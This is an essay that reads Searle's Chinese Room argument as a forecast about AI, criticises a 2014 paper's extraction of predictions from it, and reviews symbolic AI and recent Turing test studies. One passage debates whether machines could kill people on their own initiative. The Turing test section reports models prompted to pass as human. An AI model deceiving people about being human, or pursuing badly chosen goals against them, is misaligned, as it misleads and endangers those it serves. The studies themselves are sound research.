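# Searle's Chinese Room argument read as a prediction about AI

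## What did Searle argue in 1980, and did he say what machines would be unable to do?

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand language just by running a program. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 1980 in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, with 26 commentaries. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however well the program performs. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh treated his paper as a case study in AI prediction and drew three testable expectations from it. Whether that reading is fair depends on what Searle claimed and what he left open.

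In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against a position he named strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and that its program explains human thinking. He had no objection to weak AI, the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. In Searle's usage, neither term refers to how capable a machine is, though people now often use "strong AI" to mean a very capable system.

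Searle argues that computers have syntax (the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them) but no semantics (what the symbols mean). His argument relies on the notion of intentionality, the property that mental states have of being about something. A belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather. Searle thinks that human mental states have this property in their own right, and that a computer's symbols are about something only because programmers and users interpret them that way.

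The dominant approach in 1980 was symbolic AI, in which people write explicit symbols and rules for the machine to follow. A common standard for judging machines was the Turing test, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, in which a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Today's best-known systems are instead large language models. These are neural networks, programs made up of many simple connected units, that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train them further to follow instructions and solve problems.

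### Schank's program and the room

Searle took his example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which had written programs to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives badly burnt, and he storms out without paying or tipping. Any reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer no, although this isn't stated in the story. In a second story, the customer is pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, and readers infer that he ate it. Schank's program could give the same answers because the researchers had given it a "script", a representation of what people generally know about restaurants.

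Supporters of strong AI held that such a machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle did not attribute these claims to Schank himself. He also thought that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's work and would apply equally to any other computer simulation of mental life.

To test the claims, Searle asks what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the program does. He imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are squiggles to him. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols by shape alone, so he can follow them without knowing what the symbols mean. A third batch comes with more English rules, for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back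 in response to what he receives. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program".

Searle then supposes that the programmers get so good at writing rules, and he gets so good at following them, that nobody can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, a comparison he left out when he retold the story in 1990. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English stories, even though he has everything a program could give him for the Chinese ones. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the stories either.

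Searle was more careful about the second claim, that the program explains human understanding. He allowed that running some program might be part of how people understand a story, and said only that nobody had given any reason to believe it.

A decade later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out in numbered steps. In slightly simplified wording:

1. Computer programs are purely formal; they consist of syntax.
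2. Human minds have contents; they have semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. Therefore running a program neither amounts to having a mind nor guarantees one.

He then added the premise that brains cause minds. He concluded that anything else able to cause a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's, and that it could not get them merely by running a program. "Causal powers" means whatever in the physical workings of a brain produces intentionality. Searle did not specify what that is, and he admitted that scientists were largely ignorant of it. He compared this to an electric motor that is to drive a car as fast as a petrol engine does. The motor needs at least the same power output, but we can't infer from this how it has to work.

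The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise. The room is meant to support that premise with an example of someone who has all the syntax and none of the semantics. But Searle also calls the premise a logical truth, and "at one level" true by definition, so it is unclear how much he needs the room.

### Four replies, and where the disagreement stands

Searle presented the example to AI researchers before he published it, and he labelled each reply with the universities where he had heard it.

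The systems reply, which came from Berkeley, holds that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system does, including him, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answers by having the man memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The man then contains the whole system, Searle argues, and still understands no Chinese. Defenders can say that the memorised program forms a second subsystem inside him, which understands Chinese although he does not. Searle replies that this supposed subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", whereas the English-speaking one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. He accuses his opponents of begging the question. The same charge can be made against him, since the two sides disagree about whether the subsystem knows anything more than shapes, and the man's own report about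 what he understands may not settle that.

Researchers at Yale offered the robot reply, which says that a computer inside a robot with a camera for eyes and working arms and legs would have genuine understanding. Searle first points out that they were conceding that thinking requires causal contact with the world as well as handling symbols. Then he imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the limbs, but he does not know this and goes on matching shapes. Critics who think that meaning comes from the right causal links to the world will not accept that his ignorance settles whether the robot understands.

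In the brain simulator reply, from Berkeley and M.I.T., the program copies the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle found this a strange proposal from supporters of strong AI, since the theory's appeal had been that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. In his answer, he replaced the neurons with water pipes. The man looks up in his English rules which valves to open and close, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce only the formal pattern of the firings and not their power to cause mental states. In his 1990 article, he extended the point to neural networks, using a gymnasium full of English speakers who carry out the operations of the individual units. So he would not have exempted large language models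 just because nobody wrote their rules by hand.

The many mansions reply, also from Berkeley, matters most for anyone looking for a forecast. Its claim is that engineers will one day build devices with the causal powers Searle says thought requires, whatever those turn out to be. Searle's only objection is that this trivialises strong AI by redefining it as whatever artificially produces thought, when the original thesis was a precise claim about programs.

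The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to the third premise. As Searle recounts their objection, they imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. Science later showed that it is, and might likewise show that semantics is made of syntax. Searle answers that electromagnetic waves have physical effects for physicists to investigate, while symbols considered purely as symbols have none, beyond triggering the next step of the program. The same shuffling of symbols could stand for Chinese conversation, chess moves or stock-market predictions, depending on who interprets it. That is a good reply if a running computer is only its formal description, but a critic can still say that it is a physical object with its own causes and effects. Searle accepts this, but says that any mind arising in that way would be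 due to the hardware, and so would not support strong AI.

Searle's argument remains disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* records many critical replies. Daniel Dennett, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, complained that Searle had no programme of research, only "a set of home truths to defend". More recently, Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* included the claim that large language models have fatally undermined the argument.

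### What Searle said about performance

Searle's thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, because he wants to show that understanding can be absent even then. He writes that to simulate anything, a computer needs only the right input and output and a program that turns the first into the second, and that this holds for love and pain as much as for arithmetic. He also grants that if a robot behaved like a human over a wide enough range, it would be rational, "indeed irresistible", to attribute a mind to it, until we found out that a formal program was producing the behaviour.

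A limit on performance would have been hard to defend. The Churchlands explained why in their companion article in Scientific American (1990). If some computable function leads from what a conscious person takes in to what that person does, then results by Turing and the logician Alonzo Church guarantee that a suitable symbol-manipulating machine could compute it. Nobody knew what the function was, but Searle never disputed that such a program could exist.

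Searle also did not think that only brains could have minds. In his view, an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think. He thought other chemistry might work too, and that Martians might have intentionality despite being made of different stuff. He calls this "an empirical question", like whether something with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. In 1990 he described the prospect of building thinking systems artificially as "up for grabs" and mentioned silicon chips and vacuum tubes as possible materials. In a letter to The New York Review of Books that year, he denied ever having held that being made of transistors would prevent a computer from being conscious. He still thought artificial minds were possible in 2014, in a passage that New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but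 not quite [biology]* (2017) reprinted. There he compared an artificial brain to an artificial heart, which pumps blood without containing any muscle tissue. Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) summed up the thought experiment as an argument that AI could never be conscious, which is a stronger claim than Searle had made.

His comments on working systems follow the same pattern. In the 1990 article he sided with AI researchers against critics who pick a favourite human speciality, such as falling in love or having a sense of humour, and say computers can't do it. He agreed with the researchers that this was moving the goalposts. In 1999, reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books, he discussed Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He described a "Chess Room", in which a man who does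 not know chess wins by following a rule book. He also said he would assume that computers "can and will do everything" Kurzweil expected of them, since such successes had no bearing on consciousness. He assumed this for the sake of argument and was not predicting that computers would succeed or fail. His one forecast in the review, which no test of what a machine can do would check, was that we are "most unlikely" to produce consciousness in nonbiological materials until we know how the brain causes it.

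When IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Searle wrote about it in the *Wall Street Journal*. In the extracts Brad Warthen quotes in *Just FYI*, Searle repeats the Chinese Room argument and concludes that Watson understands nothing, because "Symbols are not meanings". He does not name a question in these extracts that Watson or its successors would fail to answer.

Searle came closest to ruling out a behaviour in an October 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes the relevant passages. Searle allows that for many purposes the right behaviour is enough, and that if a computer can fly airplanes, drive cars and win at chess, nobody needs to care whether it is conscious. But he says that the prospect of superintelligent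 computers rising up and killing us by themselves "is not a real danger", because they have no motivation, autonomy or agency. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, includes a longer extract. There Searle finds it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill everyone in sight, but he calls it unrealistic that computers would set out to do so from their own beliefs and desires.

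Searle may have meant only that a machine which killed people would not really have wanted to, which restates the Chinese Room argument and leaves the danger unchanged. If he meant that the killing would not happen, he was predicting behaviour, and the argument cannot support such a prediction because it starts by granting perfect outward behaviour. Olle Häggström makes this point with chess programs in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*. A program that tunes itself by playing against itself may develop a tendency to double its rooks on a particular file, without instructions from any programmer. Even if it only imitates a desire to do so, it still moves the rooks there. MIRI likewise objected that Bostrom was worried about machines that plan very well in pursuit of badly chosen goals, which does not require malice. These criticisms seem right. But even if Searle's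 remark is read as a forecast, it is about what machines would do on their own initiative, and it does not mention any task that they would be unable to perform.

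## What did the 2014 paper extract, and is the extraction fair?

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, agreed that Searle had set no limit on what machines can do, but they still drew three predictions from his paper and judged two of them correct. They relied more on the intuitions around the thought experiment than on the thought experiment itself, and they added an assumption that Searle never made about how hard it is to fake understanding.

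### How the method works

Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He and his co-authors wanted better ways to judge AI forecasts, a field where forecasters rarely get quick feedback. They tested their methods on five famous cases. Searle's paper was the most extreme, and they called it "explicitly anti-predictive".

The 2014 paper counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. The statement doesn't need a date, but someone who believes it must expect a different future from someone who doesn't. The law of conservation of energy is a prediction in this sense, because anyone who accepts it expects every perpetual motion machine to fail.

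The 2014 paper sorts predictions into four types. The first, timelines and outcome predictions, gives a date for a milestone, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000. Scenarios describe what will follow if some condition holds, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI is cheap and easily copied. Plans are claims that a method will work if somebody carries it out, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. The last type, "issues and metastatements", covers everything else, including obstacles to particular approaches, claims that AI is impossible, and general claims about the field.

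The authors also list six ways of arriving at a prediction:

- causal models
- non-causal models, which extend a trend without explaining it
- the outside view, which groups the case with others that look similar
- philosophical arguments
- expert judgement
- non-expert judgement

When a claim about AI can't be tested as stated, the 2014 paper looks for a testable claim close to it. For a philosophical argument, this can mean setting the argument aside and working from the intuitions that make it persuasive. The philosopher may reject the resulting claim, but the paper doesn't treat that as a reason to rule it out. The aim is to make more of the philosophical literature usable for forecasting.

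Their short example is an argument that the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961. Any formal system that contains arithmetic has a "Gödel sentence", which in effect means that the system cannot prove that sentence. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, as people supposedly can. This is hard to test because Lucas names no task at which the machine would fail. Armstrong and his co-authors take the underlying intuition to be that such sentences cause trouble for anyone building an AI, and they extract the prediction "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs".

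The extraction loses a great deal. Lucas said "impossible", but the extracted version has only "a problem", which even people who think he was completely wrong could accept. An earlier paper from the same project, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), is worded even more mildly, with self-reference as an issue that programmers will have to deal with somehow. The 2014 paper warns against stretching an argument one dislikes or trimming one's own, and asks for "the most reasonable falsifiable version". But it gives no procedure for deciding which version that is, so a lot depends on the extractor's judgement.

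### From the room to three predictions

Armstrong and colleagues classify Searle's paper as a mixture of "issues and metastatements" and a scenario, supported by philosophical argument and expert judgement. They don't think his expertise can carry the argument, because other philosophers disagree with him. In their view it needs four assumptions:

- The room preserves the relevant properties of the AI's program.
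- Intuitions about the room are therefore a guide to algorithms.
- The room really does only manipulate symbols, without understanding them.
- Humans, by contrast, really do understand.

The argument will not convince readers who don't share these intuitions. One of the three authors drops the last assumption and explains the gap by suggesting that people may also be purely syntactic beings, whose mental symbols match real things because evolution selected for the match.

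None of the four assumptions says how well a machine will perform, so a forecast has to come from somewhere else. The authors notice that Searle's paper contains several arguments that he did not clearly separate. He criticises mistakes in the AI research of his day, for example, although such mistakes should be irrelevant to a pure thought experiment. From this surrounding material they take three predictions:

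1. Philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and semantics may help people design better AI.
2. The proponents of symbolic AI wrongly credit simple symbol-manipulating machines with understanding, and their approach will not succeed.
3. Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the functional properties of the mind.

The prediction about philosophy starts from Searle's objection to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. If Searle was right, one can ask whether a more complicated machine could have beliefs and what attributes it would need. The authors suppose that these attributes would be useful in an AI. Progress in "understanding understanding" would then probably make AI easier to design, unless designers already grasped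 the concepts.

Searle brought up the thermostat to ask whether strong AI could be a science of the mind, and the passage contains no advice for engineers. He thought that a theory on which thermostats, telephones and light switches all have beliefs could not tell us what distinguishes minds from anything else. He said he was asserting this without argument because refuting McCarthy was not the aim of his article.

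The example for symbolic AI is SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd whose vocabulary included "red", "block", "big" and "pick up". When told to pick up a big red block, it responded with a suitable action. Armstrong and his co-authors read Searle as saying, in part, that these suggestive labels did not make the program understand the concepts. They add that SHRDLU could not understand the same concepts in a more general environment, and that its designers were missing something.

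The prediction about brain-like components comes from an imagined race between two teams trying to build an AI that will pass the Turing test. One team uses standard programming techniques on a computer, and the other builds its machine out of brain tissue or something like it. There is no other reason to favour either team. If Searle is right, the programmers' machine will not understand anything, while their rivals' machine may. The authors add what they call a reasonable assumption, that it is harder to simulate understanding without having it. It follows that the team with the brain-like components is more likely to win.

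Armstrong and Sotala had tried a different version of this in 2012. They compared a project based on advanced algorithms with one based on modified human brains, and asked which was more likely to produce something that *seemed conscious*. They added the assumption that it is "easier to seem conscious when one actually is". They conceded that Searle's argument might have no formal link to this prediction, but held that the intuitive reasons for believing one are also good reasons for believing the other. The 2012 version is easier to defend, because people often talk about consciousness and notice it in each other, and a conscious being would know the subject at first hand. It is less obvious why a machine that lacks understanding, in Searle's sense, should do worse in every other kind of conversation.

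The 2014 paper judges the predictions about philosophy and symbolic AI correct, "the move away from GOFAI being the proof of this". (GOFAI, "good old-fashioned AI", is another name for symbolic AI.) It says it is too early to judge the prediction about brain-like components. *AI prediction case study 3* (2013), an earlier version that Armstrong posted on the forum LessWrong, lists the same three predictions but gives no verdicts.

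### Does understanding make a machine perform better?

The race depends mostly on the assumption that a system without understanding is less likely to succeed, which fits badly with Searle's view that the right program is enough to simulate anything. His example of ability without understanding was his desk adding machine, which can calculate but has no intentionality, and nobody would expect it to do sums better if it understood numbers.

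Searle could consistently have accepted the assumption. Granting that a suitable program is possible leaves open how hard it would be to find. Someone could believe both that a program can do everything a person does and that engineers would reach that level of ability sooner with a machine that understands. But the second belief needs its own argument, and neither Searle nor the 2014 paper gave one.

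A follower of Searle might want the linking assumption because it would help answer a puzzle about evolution that David Cole describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Natural selection acts on behaviour. If a creature without understanding can behave exactly like one with it, as Searle allows, then understanding brings no advantage and it is unclear why it evolved. Under the linking assumption, understanding could have evolved because it was the easier route to clever behaviour. Even then, what was easier for evolution need not be easier for engineers, who have different materials and can copy the results of human thought directly.

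The prediction about philosophy depends on the same assumption, though less obviously. The 2014 paper says that the attributes a machine needs in order to have beliefs would be useful to build in. On Searle's account, the missing attribute is the brain's causal powers, and a program without them could still give perfect answers. Identifying those powers might therefore not help someone who wanted a better program, though it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to create a mind.

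### Problems with the wording and the verdicts

The word "may" makes the prediction about philosophy almost impossible to refute. Even if AI improved for decades without any help from philosophers, it would still be true that philosophy may help. In their derivation, Armstrong and his co-authors made the firmer claim that progress would "likely" make AI easier to design, but they weakened it in the final list. Their own definition requires a prediction to be falsifiable, and this one barely is. A usable version would be that designers will take up some idea from the debate about meaning and that their systems will work better because of it.

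The evidence for the verdict is also weak. To show that philosophy helped, one would have to identify some philosophical progress and show that AI designers used it and that it made a difference. The move away from symbolic AI doesn't show any of this, because researchers can abandon an approach when it stops producing results without having learned anything from philosophers about why it stopped.

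The same event is better evidence that symbolic AI did not succeed, but that is only half of the prediction. The other half, that its proponents wrongly credited machines with understanding, is a judgement about people in 1980, not a forecast. That judgement is a fair account of Searle's view. He quoted Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of symbolic AI, as claiming that computers had exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings. Schank was more guarded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained in 1978 that by "understand" he meant that his program could build a linked causal chain representing the events of a story. Whether any of them were wrong depends on whether such programs understand, not on how popular symbolic AI was.

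Armstrong and colleagues seem inconsistent about this evidence. Before reaching their verdicts, they write that the decline of symbolic AI "cannot be claimed as vindication of Searle's approach", and that it only supports his intuition that the early designers were missing something. Shortly afterwards they treat the decline as proof of two predictions, but their earlier, more cautious statement is better.

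A forecast about symbolic AI alone also fits some of Searle's critics better than Searle. The Churchlands agreed that the room does not understand Chinese, but they blamed the kind of computation it uses and thought of the brain as a network that does not work by following rules for symbols. Andy Clark took a similar position in his 1991 book *Microcognition*, accepting that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants but arguing that Searle was wrong to extend the point to neural networks. Someone with these views has a reason to expect symbolic AI to do worse than its rivals. Searle had no such reason, because he thought all programs equally lacked understanding.

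The prediction about brain-like components has a different fault. It doesn't match the race that is supposed to support it. The losing team in the race uses standard programming techniques, but the less promising project in the final wording copies "the functional properties of the mind". A chess program that wins by searching through millions of positions uses standard programming but hardly copies the mind. The goal also changes, from passing the Turing test in the race to just success in the final wording.

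It is also unclear what counts as a brain-like component. A neural network that runs as software on ordinary chips has units loosely modelled on neurons, so it could be classed as brain-like or as just another program. Searle would class it as a program, as he did the brain simulator. A reading faithful to Searle therefore has to be about physical hardware, and even brain-like hardware might lack the necessary causal powers.

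### Hindsight

Some of these objections came up when Armstrong posted the case study on LessWrong. One commenter said that Searle's argument covers every AI a computer could run, not just symbolic AI, and that Armstrong was stretching it beyond its scope to get a falsifiable prediction. Armstrong acknowledged that he was stretching it on purpose. He said that a lot of thought and experience had gone into Searle's intuitions, and that it would be useful to get something out of them.

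The commenter then raised hindsight bias, arguing that because everyone in 2013 knew symbolic AI had fallen short, it was tempting to decide that Searle had been talking about symbolic AI all along. The commenter thought the approach had failed because of complexity, which Searle did not discuss. Armstrong answered in *AI prediction case study 3* that he had not said these were good falsifiable predictions, "just that they were there". He added that Searle had cogently criticized misleading terms, which implied that programs had more capacity than they did.

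That is a reasonable defence of the forum post, which only lists the predictions, but a weaker defence of the 2014 paper, which marks two of them correct. In its discussion of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where researchers set out their early hopes for AI, the paper also says that anyone assessing an old prediction must put aside all knowledge of later events and use only what people knew at the time. A reader in 1980 who followed this rule would have learned from Searle that no program understands anything, and that a program might nevertheless answer as well as a native speaker. It is hard to see how that reader would have concluded that symbolic AI in particular was going to fail.

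A reader of Armstrong's forum post announcing the preprint made a related complaint, that famous predictions are not a fair sample because people remember outsiders who were right and experts who were spectacularly wrong. Armstrong called this a "very valid point", but thought overconfidence also shows up where selection is not a problem, as in conference polls. Searle's case involves a further selection, because the authors chose which of his intuitions to turn into forecasts. They could have used his remark about how irresistible it would be to attribute a mind to a humanlike robot, which is testable and much closer to his text. They did extract a similar prediction from Kurzweil's book, that humans will perceive feelings in AIs.

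Hindsight is least likely to have shaped the prediction about brain-like components. When Armstrong and colleagues submitted their paper in March 2013, symbolic AI had been in decline for decades, but nobody had yet won anything like the race between the two teams. Whatever its faults as a reading of Searle, this prediction could not have been fitted to a known result.

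## Did symbolic AI fail, and did brain-like machines win?

Symbolic AI did not produce the general intelligence its founders hoped to build from hand-written symbols and rules. This agrees with the forecast that Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh drew from Searle's paper, but other critics had foreseen the trouble in more detail and for different reasons. The forecast about brain-like components is harder to judge, because the machines that now pass the Turing test are neural networks running on ordinary chips, and it is unclear whether they count as brain-like.

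### What became of symbolic AI

SHRDLU worked because its world contained only simulated blocks and a few other shapes on a table. No one, including Winograd, managed to extend its methods to everyday conversation. Winograd later turned against the approach, and in 1986 he and Fernando Flores argued in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* that programs like SHRDLU could not understand language.

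Expert systems had more practical success. These were collections of if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. Stanford's MYCIN, for example, recommended antibiotics. In a blind evaluation in 1979, outside experts rated its choices for meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford's doctors. Companies bought many such systems in the 1980s, but the market shrank towards the end of the decade. The rules were expensive to maintain, and the systems could make serious mistakes on cases just outside their subject.

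Douglas Lenat thought symbolic AI programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write it down. By the time he died in 2023, his team had entered tens of millions of facts and rules. Cyc had some commercial users, but it never contained enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would.

Whether symbolic AI failed depends on the goal. Deep Blue won at chess with explicit rules and a great deal of search, and people still use symbolic methods to plan routes and check software. But Armstrong and colleagues define AI as a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's. No system built purely from hand-written rules has come close to that, so by their definition they were right that symbolic AI did not succeed.

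### Critics who said more than Searle

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the field fifteen years before Searle in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, he argued that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language, and he stressed how much people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise objects. He also noticed that AI projects tended to begin with quick successes and lofty claims, then run into unexpected difficulties and disappoint, and he expected the optimism of 1965 to fade in the same way. In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues judge that he was often "right for the right reasons", although he had no expertise in AI.

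Dreyfus went wrong when he took this further and suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, and that in the long run researchers would have to think about "non-digital automata". That is close to the prediction about brain-like components. Dreyfus stated it explicitly, whereas the 2014 paper had to infer its version from Searle's intuitions.

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave their procedures names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believed the names. He suggested calling the procedure something like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood. The 2014 paper finds the same complaint about suggestive labels in Searle, but McDermott made it four years before Searle did and included a test. McDermott's complaint also doesn't require the view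 that no program can ever understand. He wanted better programs, and a program could in principle pass his test.

Searle offered no such way to tell programs apart, and he named SHRDLU and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA among the programs his argument covered. Someone in 1980 who wanted to know which projects would stall, and on what kind of task, would have learned more from Dreyfus or McDermott. Searle thanked both Dreyfus and Winograd in his acknowledgements, so some of the intuitions that the 2014 paper credits to him may have come from people who knew the programs' weaknesses better than he did.

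### Was the problem complexity?

The commenter who objected to *AI prediction case study 3* gave a rival explanation with two parts. The first is that common knowledge is too complex for explicit formal models. To understand the story of the burnt hamburger, Schank's program needed a script for restaurants. But a human reader also knows that burnt food tastes bad, that angry people leave, and that a man who has stormed out probably won't come back for his dinner. Each of these generalizations has exceptions, which have exceptions of their own.

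The other part is that reasoning with so much knowledge takes too long, because the possible chains of inference multiply. If ten rules apply at every step, there are ten billion chains of ten steps, and most of them are useless. The mathematician James Lighthill had already blamed this "combinatorial explosion" for AI's disappointments in a 1973 report to the British research council.

Neither difficulty is about whether symbols mean something to the machine. In his thought experiment, Searle supposes that the programmers become good enough at writing rules to overcome both.

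The decline of symbolic AI does little to help us choose between these explanations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that symbolic AI had a 90% chance of failing on Searle's view, with the 2014 paper's linking assumption added, and an 80% chance on the complexity view. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Someone who thought that one of the two explanations was correct, and that they were equally likely, would go from 50% to about 53% in favour of Searle's. The decline is strong evidence against the optimists, though. If an optimist in 1980 would have put the chance of failure at 20%, the decline favours Searle's view over the optimist's by 4.5 to 1, and the complexity view over the optimist's by 4 to 1.

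Programs that learn from data later succeeded on the same kind of computer where hand-written rules had failed. This is less surprising on the complexity view, because nobody has to write down the knowledge that a system picks up from text. On Searle's view a learned program is still only a program, and the linking assumption gives it the same handicap. Anyone who counts the decline of symbolic AI in his favour should therefore also count the success of learned programs against him. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of this success was 50% on the complexity view and 20% on Searle's. Multiplying that ratio of 0.4 by 1.125 gives odds of 0.45, which lowers our reader's probability for Searle's explanation to about 31%. Other numbers would give other results, and Searle could be right about understanding even if complexity explains the whole failure.

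### Symbols in combination with learning

Symbolic tools have done much better when combined with learned models. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's large language model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

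Lean works almost purely by symbol manipulation. It checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and Searle's man could do the same, given enough time, without knowing what a prime number is. But Lean did not find the proof. The founders of symbolic AI expected intelligence to come from rules, and here the rules were used only for checking, so the example limits the verdict on symbolic AI without reversing it. Lenat had come to a similar view about Cyc. In his last paper, written with Gary Marcus in 2023, he proposed combining it with language models.

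The 2014 paper used the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date in advance. Armstrong and colleagues distinguished "grind", where more work and resources reliably produce a solution, from problems that need new insights. They said that if building a true AI is as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, forecasts of its arrival should have much larger error bars. They treated the two as separate problems and did not consider that AI might help solve the Riemann hypothesis.

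### Machines that pass the Turing test

The race in the 2014 paper is to build a machine that passes the Turing test, and several groups have now run that test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two studies with five-minute conversations. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a study with 15-minute conversations.

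In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. An interrogator who can't tell them apart will pick the machine half the time, so 50% is the usual standard for passing. The five-minute studies had 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, who played 1,023 games. The longer study had 205 participants and 396 games. Some models received only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave some background. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

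| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | not tested |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the people it competed against. Jones and Bergen mention that in earlier three-party tests, interrogators spotted older language models more than 90% of the time.

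ELIZA, which works by simple hand-written rules, did badly, but so did GPT-4o with the minimal prompt. A neural network was clearly not enough for success, and instructions about how to behave made a large difference. ELIZA is also a poor representative of symbolic AI, since it was never a serious attempt at general intelligence. Turing forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction and not his criterion for passing. The 50% standard matters because ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, would have missed a standard based on that forecast by only seven percentage points.

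A critic could object that researchers who write the persona prompt do some of the machine's work. To address this, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that human participants received and had it write its own prompt. They ran their test in Finnish and expected the model to fail because it would have been trained on much less Finnish than English. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed. But 36 verdicts are too few to rule out a real advantage for the judges, such as being right 60% of the time and wrong 30%.

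Machines do less well in some other settings. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that converse by speech, and human judges classified 73% of the dialogues correctly. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including captioning pictures and word association, and found the gap between humans and AI narrowing but not closed.

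These results show that machines can pass the ordinary text version of the test with lay judges. They are weaker evidence of intelligence in general. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the San Diego games, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems. This hardly matters for the 2014 paper's race, because the goal was to pass the Turing test.

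### Which team won?

The answer depends on what "brain-like components" means.

**Physical components.** If the phrase refers to hardware, the brain-like team has lost so far. All the language models that passed ran on conventional chips. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, can be combined into large systems such as Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, which has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Their main attraction is lower energy use. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model to Intel's Loihi 2 neuromorphic chip and reported better speed and energy use than comparable models on a small conventional processor. The model had 370 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, about a thousandth as many as the Llama model in the San Diego trials. It was still a language model, so it used the other team's method on brain-like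 hardware.
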